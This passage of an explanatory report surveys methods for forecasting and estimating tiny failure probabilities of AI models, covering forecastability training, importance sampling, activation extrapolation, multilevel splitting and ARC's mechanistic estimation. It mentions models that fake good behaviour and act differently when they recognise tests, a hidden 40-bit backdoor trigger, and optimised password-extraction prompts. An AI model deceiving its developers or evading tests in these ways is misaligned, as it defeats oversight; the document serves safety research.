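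Schwarzer and Niekum make the same point about the generalised Pareto distribution, a more flexible curve that can fit all three types of tail. It can correct errors about the tail's shape but provides no information about a group missing from the data. They also prove that the distributions of scores in the test and in deployment can be almost identical by standard overall measures while their extreme values differ by any amount. In the example, removing the rare language would change only one query in 100,000.

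The rule of three gives only a weak limit here. If 1,000 random queries contain none from some group, the developer can be 95% confident that the group makes up at most 0.3% of all queries, or 3,000 in a million. The test would need about 300,000 queries to have a 95% chance of including even one in the rare language.

A developer who thinks of the language in advance can find the failures with a separate test of 1,000 queries in that language. Failures are much harder to find on kinds of input that nobody has thought of. The model with the 40-bit trigger in the previous section is an extreme case, since its behaviour on ordinary inputs may give no sign that the trigger exists.

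### Training a model to fail predictably

Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model so that its failures are easier to forecast. They randomly split a set of tasks into a small test set and a large deployment set, fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test set, and compare its forecasts with the actual highest scores in the deployment set. Their forecastability loss is the sum of the squared errors, with different weights for different deployment sizes. They train the model to reduce this loss, using a new random split at each step so that the model cannot memorise which tasks are in which set.

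A model trained on this loss alone can make the forecast accurate by failing more often, since the forecast is usually too high. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore block any part of an update that would raise a task's risk score. They also add a second term to the loss to discourage damage to the model's ordinary behaviour.

In their main experiment with a language model, the researchers used Qwen3-0.6B, a small model with 0.6 billion weights. They put a one-token password in the model's instructions and told the model never to reveal it. Most of the prompts were handwritten attempts to extract the password, but a few ended in text that an algorithm had optimised to extract it. These optimised prompts were rare enough that a test set of 44 prompts usually contained none, while a deployment set of 891 almost always contained at least one.

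After training, the squared error of the forecast for the worst prompt was about 60 times smaller on passwords the model had not seen in training. A typical forecast had been off by a factor of nearly 60, and was now off by a factor of less than 2. Training the model directly to keep the password secret reduced the squared error by a factor of less than 20. Both methods reduced the highest probability of a leak by about 40 orders of magnitude. In a first run with the larger Qwen3-8B, the squared error fell by a factor of only 1.4. Schwarzer and Niekum attribute this partly to prompts that made leaks common before training and partly to the amount of training.

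They also trained a program to cross a small grid. About 0.15% of the layouts had many traps and the rest had none. With 96 layouts in the test and 1,920 in deployment, there is about an 82% chance that the dangerous kind appears in deployment but not in the test. Training made the squared error about 14 times smaller, roughly the same reduction as ordinary training to reach the goal produced. After a simple correction fitted to other forecasts, the error was 52 times smaller, compared with 26 times for ordinary training with the same correction.

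Results on real prompts are much weaker. In Schwarzer and Niekum's first training runs on WildChat prompts, which based the risk score on offensive words, the models stopped working. The trained models they checked gave no usable reply to any of 16 ordinary prompts, and most of the replies consisted of asterisks. The forecasts seemed to improve greatly at all four model sizes, but such broken models are easy to forecast, and Schwarzer and Niekum do not count these runs as evidence for their method.

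A later version of the training limits how far the risk scores can move. On WildChat prompts, it made the squared error about 3.2 times smaller, and the models answered 79 of 80 ordinary prompts normally. On the password task, with a harder set of prompts, it made the squared error about 4.4 times smaller.

This training does not solve the problem of the unseen group. The passwords in the final evaluation were new to the model, but the method of attack was not, because Schwarzer and Niekum had put optimised prompts in the training sets. A kind of input that is missing from both the training sets and the test has no effect on the forecastability loss, so training does not directly make the model safer on it.

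## Estimating tiny failure probabilities from a model's internals

A test doesn't show how a model responds to kinds of input that the test leaves out, but the model's weights determine those responses. Someone with access to the weights could therefore try to estimate how often the model fails without waiting to see a failure.

Low-probability estimation means estimating the probability of a model behaviour that is too rare to appear in any affordable random sample. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, define the problem for a model M, a distribution D over inputs x, and a rule C that gives an output 1 if it shows the behaviour and 0 if it does not. The quantity to estimate is

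Pr(C(M(x)) = 1), with x drawn from D.

The simplest estimate of a behaviour's probability is the fraction of randomly sampled inputs that produce it. If the true probability is 10⁻¹⁰, a sample of a million inputs has a 99.99% chance of containing no example, which makes the estimate zero. If the true probability is 10⁻²⁰, the estimate is almost certain to be zero as well. The two cases almost always give the same estimate, although in a trillion uses the first behaviour would occur about 100 times and the second almost certainly never.

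### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws inputs from a different distribution Q, in which the behaviour is more common, and corrects for the change. If an input x has probability P(x) under the original distribution and Q(x) under Q, each draw of x that shows the behaviour counts as P(x)/Q(x) instead of 1. The expected value of the sample average is then the behaviour's probability under the original distribution, as long as Q can produce every input that shows the behaviour.

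Suppose the 40-bit trigger described earlier consists entirely of 1s, so that a uniformly random input makes the model fail with probability 2⁻⁴⁰. If we instead sample each of those bits as 1 with probability 0.9, the model fails on 0.9⁴⁰, or about 1.5%, of inputs. To correct for the changed sampling, we weight each failure by (0.5/0.9)⁴⁰, or about 6 × 10⁻¹¹. A sample of 10,000 inputs would contain about 148 failures, and the estimate would typically be within about 8% of the truth. But this method requires knowing which value to favour for each bit. If we had favoured 0s, we would almost certainly have seen no failures and estimated zero.

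Wu and Hilton studied language models that always output the token with the highest score, or logit. They estimated the probability that a random input would make the model output a particular target token. Their first method adjusts the token probabilities at each input position separately. It calculates how much each possible token in that position would raise the target's logit on average, makes the helpful tokens more likely, and repeats the calculation with the new distribution.

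The second method can also find combinations of tokens that raise the target's logit, such as a matching pair at the end of the input. It takes a random walk through whole inputs, replacing one token at a time, and spends more time on inputs where that logit is high. Wu and Hilton adapted the way it chooses replacements from an attack that makes language models break their rules.

Both methods have to find inputs that trigger the behaviour, which can be infeasible even when the probability is easy to estimate. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a scrambled 256-bit summary. Nobody has a practical way to find an input with a given hash, but if we treat the hash as random, each possible hash has probability 2⁻²⁵⁶.

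### Activation extrapolation

Activation extrapolation fits a probability distribution to a model's activations, the numbers the network calculates between input and output, and estimates the probability of the behaviour from the distribution's tail. It does not need an input that triggers the behaviour.

Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), Wu and Hilton's main version, runs the model on n random inputs and records the final list of activations for each, from which the model calculates its logits. It splits each list into two parts, one along a direction that favours the target and the other containing everything else, so that the two parts are uncorrelated across the sample. QLD treats the parts as independent, so it can combine the first part from any input with the second part from any other. This turns n real lists into n² artificial ones. The estimate is the share of artificial lists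 that would make the model output the target.

Suppose the target needs a high value in both parts, and each part has a high value on one input in a thousand. A sample of a few thousand inputs will probably contain none where both values are high, but QLD can combine high values from different inputs and estimate a probability of about one in a million.

### Comparing the methods

Wu and Hilton tested these methods on transformers with one, two and four layers, trained on web text and computer code. They used eight input distributions, each of which drew the tokens independently from a source such as English words, Spanish text or Python code. For each model and distribution, they ran the model on about 4.3 billion random inputs to measure the true probabilities, and chose 256 target tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. They limited each method to 65,536 runs of the model, too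 few for ordinary sampling to be useful.

To score an estimate p̂ of a true probability p, they used the Itakura–Saito loss,

p/p̂ − ln(p/p̂) − 1.

This loss is zero for a perfect estimate and depends only on the ratio of p to p̂, so an error by a factor of ten gives the same loss for a probability of 10⁻⁹ as for 10⁻⁵. The loss is infinite if the estimate is zero. Wu and Hilton therefore used a curve fitted to the true probabilities of the other tokens to adjust each method's estimates before scoring them.

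Both importance-sampling methods did better on average than QLD. Of the two, adjusting each position separately worked better on the smaller models, and the random walk worked better on the larger ones. Wu and Hilton think this is because larger models respond more to combinations of tokens. A simpler extrapolation method than QLD, which fits a bell curve to the gap between the target's logit and the highest logit, was barely better than giving every token the same well-chosen estimate.

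They remain interested in activation extrapolation because a developer could train a model to reduce its estimated probability of bad behaviour. With importance sampling, this amounts to finding inputs that cause bad behaviour and training on them, as developers already do. Activation extrapolation doesn't search for such inputs, so training against its estimate might reduce failures that no search can find.

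The tests were also far from realistic. The tokens in real prompts are not independent, and a developer worried about a single token could block it.

### Multilevel splitting and a new scoring rule

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that the adjustment relies on true probabilities, which nobody would know in practice. They propose a loss that needs no adjustment,

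∫ (t − p)(t + s)^(−α) dt, taken from p to p̂.

The small positive number s keeps the loss finite when the estimate is zero, and α determines how much more the loss penalises underestimates than overestimates. They also multiply each token's loss by p^(α − 2), so that a given relative error adds about the same loss whatever the true probability. Like the Itakura–Saito loss, theirs is a proper scoring rule, meaning a forecaster minimises the expected loss by reporting their true best estimate.

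The table gives the cost of some errors when s is negligible. Setting α to 2 reproduces the Itakura–Saito loss.

| Estimate | α = 2 | α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 times too high | 3.6 | 16.2 |
| 10 times too high | 1.4 | 3.0 |
| 10 times too low | 6.7 | 3.0 |
| 100 times too low | 94.4 | 16.2 |

Parulekar and Liu's own method uses multilevel splitting, which breaks a very rare event into a series of less rare steps. For a score to reach a high level, it must first reach every lower level, so

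Pr(score ≥ L₃) = Pr(score ≥ L₁) × Pr(score ≥ L₂ | score ≥ L₁) × Pr(score ≥ L₃ | score ≥ L₂).

An event with a probability of about 10⁻⁹ can be split into 30 steps, each with probability one half, and a modest sample is enough to estimate each step's probability.

Parulekar and Liu apply this to activations. Their score is the target's logit minus the highest of the other logits, so the model outputs the target when the score is above zero. They fit a heavy-tailed distribution to the activations from random inputs and draw many points from it. The method sets a score threshold that some of the points reach, discards the others, and replaces them with copies of the remaining points. It then moves the copies at random, rejecting any move that takes a point below the threshold. It repeats this with increasing thresholds until the threshold reaches zero, then multiplies the fractions of points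 kept at each step to estimate the probability of the target output.

On Wu and Hilton's models and input distributions, the ranking of the methods depended on the loss. With α = 1.5, splitting beat every other method on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with QLD on the two-layer model. With α = 2, QLD did better than splitting. QLD's estimates tended to be too high, especially for the rarest tokens, and the loss with α = 2 penalizes high estimates much less than low ones. The two importance-sampling methods often found no trigger for the rarest tokens and returned zero.

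Parulekar and Liu attribute QLD's overestimates to its assumption that uncorrelated parts are independent. Suppose the first part is 10 or −10, with equal probability, on 1% of inputs, the second part is 10 or −10, with equal probability, on a different 1%, and both are otherwise zero. The parts are uncorrelated, but they are never both nonzero on the same input, so their sum never reaches 20. QLD would combine a 10 from one input with a 10 from another and estimate the probability of reaching 20 as 0.005 × 0.005, or one in 40,000.

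Dependence can also make QLD's estimate too low. If both parts are large on the same 1% of inputs, with independent signs, they are still uncorrelated, but their sum reaches 20 on one input in 400. QLD would again estimate one in 40,000, 100 times too low. So the overestimates that Parulekar and Liu found result from these models' activations, and QLD might underestimate the probability for other models.

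Parulekar and Liu's own method makes a related assumption, because the distribution they fit treats the coordinates of the rescaled activations as independent. They acknowledge this and trace some severe underestimates to a poor fit in the tails. Splitting's errors also varied more from token to token than QLD's, and some of the points it uses may be activations that no actual text would produce. They therefore present the estimates as diagnostic evidence and not as a guarantee of safety.

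### Three conditions and a million million million samples

Wu and Hilton wrote their paper at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which aims to estimate the probability of catastrophic behaviour without finding an input that causes it. ARC's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* explains why this could matter for a model that only pretends to behave well. Such a model might be extremely good at recognising tests, but it would probably still have a tiny chance of mistaking a test for real use. Its probability of catastrophic behaviour on test inputs would then be higher than an honest model's. Even a rough estimate of this probability could reveal the difference, which would be too small to detect by running any practical number of tests.

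ARC's *Competing with sampling* uses a simple example to show how knowing a model's structure could help. A detector flags an output as catastrophic only if it meets three conditions, and we know from the structure of the model and the detector that the conditions are independent. If each condition has a probability of 10⁻⁶, all three hold with probability

10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸.

Estimating this probability directly would take about 10¹⁸ samples. ARC's calculation instead uses about three million, or about a million for each of three conditions, and multiplies the resulting estimates.

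Three million samples, one million for each of the three conditions, would give only a very rough estimate. On average, a million samples contain one input that meets a given condition, and there is a 37% chance that they contain none. The product of the three estimates would be zero about 75% of the time, because a single zero estimate makes it zero. With 100 million samples for each condition, the product would typically be within about 17% of the truth, and the total of 300 million samples would still be less than a billionth of 10¹⁸.

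The bigger risk is that the conditions are not independent. Suppose one in a thousand of the inputs that meet the first condition also meets the other two. The true probability is then 10⁻⁹, a billion times the estimate, but three million samples would have only about a 0.3% chance of including an input that meets all three. Since sampling is unlikely to reveal the dependence, any argument for independence has to be based on the model's structure.

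### The matching sampling principle

An estimate of a model's average behaviour is mechanistic if it is deduced from the model's weights, without assuming that untested inputs resemble tested ones. ARC has no formal definition of the term. To adapt one of its examples, suppose a simple argument suggests that a network's average output over about a million inputs is zero, but we check 100 inputs and the output is 1 every time. Sampling would estimate the average as 1. A mechanistic estimate with no further information would adjust only for the 100 inputs we checked, giving an average of about 0.0001.

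This seems perverse if the network always outputs 1. ARC answers that there should then be a short explanation of why it does, and that accounting for this explanation should raise the estimate to 1.

The matching sampling principle is ARC's conjecture that mechanistic estimates can always do at least as well as random sampling. In its main version, a network's output depends on a context c as well as an input x, and the task is to estimate the average output over x for a given c. The principle claims that every type of network has an estimator with the following property. For *all* settings of the weights, there is an explanation, no longer than roughly the list of weights itself, that allows the estimator to compete with any number N of random samples. It may take only about as long as running the network N times, and its errors must satisfy

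average over c of (estimate − true average)² ≤ (1/N) × average over c of the output's variance.

"For all weights" includes networks that somebody has designed to be hard to analyse. The accuracy requirement is weaker because it covers only the average over random contexts, so some contexts can have larger errors. By Markov's inequality, a mean squared error of 10⁻⁶ allows errors of 0.01 in up to 1% of contexts. ARC introduced contexts because an explanation could otherwise just state the answer. A short explanation cannot list the answers for a huge number of contexts.

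Matching sampling is also a low standard for rare failures. If a failure has a probability of 10⁻¹⁸ in every context, an estimator that always returns zero has a squared error of 10⁻³⁶. A million random samples have an expected squared error of 10⁻²⁴, so returning zero is accurate enough to satisfy the inequality. ARC hopes that an estimator able to match sampling for all weights would have to use a network's structure, and would therefore do far better than sampling on trained networks, which have a lot of structure. This is plausible but is an additional claim.

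The main version also gives no method for finding the explanation. A second version pairs each training algorithm with an explaining algorithm that takes about as long to run. Its accuracy requirement averages over the random choices made in training as well as over contexts, so it allows bad estimates for some unlucky training runs.

### Wide networks with random weights

ARC has shown that a mechanistic estimate can beat sampling for wide networks with random weights. Here the weights are the context, so the guarantee holds on average over random weights rather than for every choice of weights.

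*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies networks with n neurons in each layer, whose inputs are n independent Gaussian numbers. Given the weights of a particular network, it estimates the average of each output over random inputs. Most earlier theorems about wide random networks instead fix the input and average over the weights.

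A crude version of the method would pass only means and variances from layer to layer. Suppose the weighted sum in each neuron of a layer has a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. ReLU replaces the negative sums with zero, which raises the mean to 1/√(2π), or about 0.4. The mean of a weighted sum in the next layer is therefore about 0.4 times the total of that neuron's incoming weights. We can continue this way to the output without running the network on any input.

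Wu and colleagues pass on more information, in the form of cumulants. The first-order cumulants are the means, and the second-order ones are the variances and covariances. Higher-order cumulants are all zero for a Gaussian distribution, so they measure how the activations differ from a Gaussian. At each layer, the method first calculates exactly how the weights change the cumulants, then approximates the effect of ReLU with a truncated series of polynomials. It tracks cumulants up to a chosen order K, and its estimate is the mean at the output.

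ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* describes a general approach of this kind, which alternates between computing one step exactly and simplifying the result. Without the simplification, the description of the activations would soon become too large to handle.

The terms that Wu and colleagues drop are small because the weights are random and the layers are wide. In a layer of width n, the covariance between two different neurons is typically around 1/√n, so its higher powers quickly become negligible. A neuron's own variance does not shrink as n grows, so terms in which the same neuron appears more than once need separate treatment. With this treatment, the mean squared error fell roughly in proportion to 1/nᴷ for large n, but when Wu and colleagues left it out, the error stopped falling as n grew.

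They prove that, for a fixed number of layers, their best version needs about 1/n as much computation as sampling to reach the same mean squared error, up to a constant factor. The proof requires a small enough target error and polynomial activation functions, which rules out ReLU, but experiments with ReLU gave similar results.

For networks 256 neurons wide, the method beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and about 10 to 100 with four. With eight hidden layers, it did worse than sampling when K was 4. These comparisons count arithmetic operations. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that the method is often slower than sampling in running time, because nobody has seriously optimised the code.

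Wu and colleagues also tested the method on rare events by estimating the probability that a neuron's final weighted sum exceeds 3. They allowed it about as much computation as 5,695 random samples, which are too few to be much use for probabilities far below 1 in 5,695. The method's typical error was below 30% for probabilities of about 2 × 10⁻⁶, which is 100 times smaller. It still beat the alternatives down to nearly 2 × 10⁻⁸.

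The estimate changes smoothly with the weights, so a developer can also use it for training. Wu and colleagues trained a student network 8 neurons wide to imitate a random network 16 neurons wide, using the mechanistic estimate of the difference between them. The training worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training. They suggest the estimates may have become less reliable as the student's weights stopped being random.

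### What training changes

Training selects weights for the behaviour they produce, so a trained network can be very different from a typical random one. ARC wrote in 2024 that treating a trained network as random would give a "terrible estimate" of its chance of catastrophic behaviour. Training can also make important particular high-order cumulants that the method for random networks would leave out.

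Suppose 20 neurons each output 1 or −1 with equal probability, and training has made their product always 1. Any 19 of them can still be independent of each other, so a method that tracks cumulants only up to the fourth order would miss this dependence. If later layers multiply the 20 outputs together, the method would estimate the product's average as 0 instead of 1. Checking every group of 20 is infeasible, because a layer of 256 neurons contains more than 10²⁹ of them.

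Describing one layer at a time can also lose information. In an example from ARC, the first layer calculates a complicated yes-or-no function h(x) and passes on both x and the answer. The second layer calculates h(x) again and outputs 1 if the two answers match. They always match, but if h is too complicated to analyze, the method treats the two answers as independent coin tosses and estimates that they match half the time.

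ARC proposes to give the estimator "advice" about which high-order relationships to track, and to update this advice after each training step. It compares this to a proof by induction, in which random networks are the base case and the update is the inductive step. The advice could, for example, be a new distribution over weights. A trained network's weights are atypical of the distribution used to initialize it, but they may be typical of some more structured distribution. The estimator could then treat them as a random draw from that distribution. ARC doubts that this idea works exactly as stated.

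Watching the training may be necessary as well as convenient. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so that nobody can feasibly learn more from its code than from its inputs and outputs. If someone scrambled a network's weights this way, studying the finished weights would reveal no more than testing the network. A researcher at ARC argued in 2026 that recording structure as training adds it could avoid this problem. A company that received only the finished network could not do this.

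Accurate estimation is also computationally hard in general. A network might misbehave only when its input makes a complicated logical formula true, and deciding whether any input does so can be infeasible. ARC accepts this but argues that its estimates only have to be good enough to detect a model that misbehaves deliberately. If training produced that tendency, the information needed to notice it was available to a process that used no more computation than training. This argument is encouraging, but nobody has yet turned it into a method.

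Another difficulty is that Wu and colleagues start from a Gaussian distribution, which has a known formula, but there is no formula for the distribution of prompts that people send to a language model. The same researcher at ARC would learn about the prompts from samples, reasoning that training may have shaped the model to deceive its developers, whereas nothing has shaped the world's data to do so. But the estimate still depends on the input distribution. If a model fails only on one particular input, and the developers' distribution gives that input almost no probability, even a perfect estimate of the failure probability could be tiny.

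None of these results gives a mechanistic estimate that beats sampling for a trained network of useful size. In 2022, Fischer and colleagues used means and covariances to train networks on tasks such as recognising handwritten digits, but these networks were far smaller than a modern language model. ARC reported in 2025 that it had made substantial progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer, where training changes only the second set of weights, but its solution was incomplete. A researcher at ARC wrote in 2026 that the organisation did not fully understand a single non-trivial problem of identifying learned structure, and that continued failure would be "a huge red flag".

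Importance sampling, QLD and multilevel splitting work on trained language models, but the largest model that Wu and Hilton or Parulekar and Liu tested had four layers. Jones and colleagues made forecasts for much larger commercial models, but did not use the models' weights.
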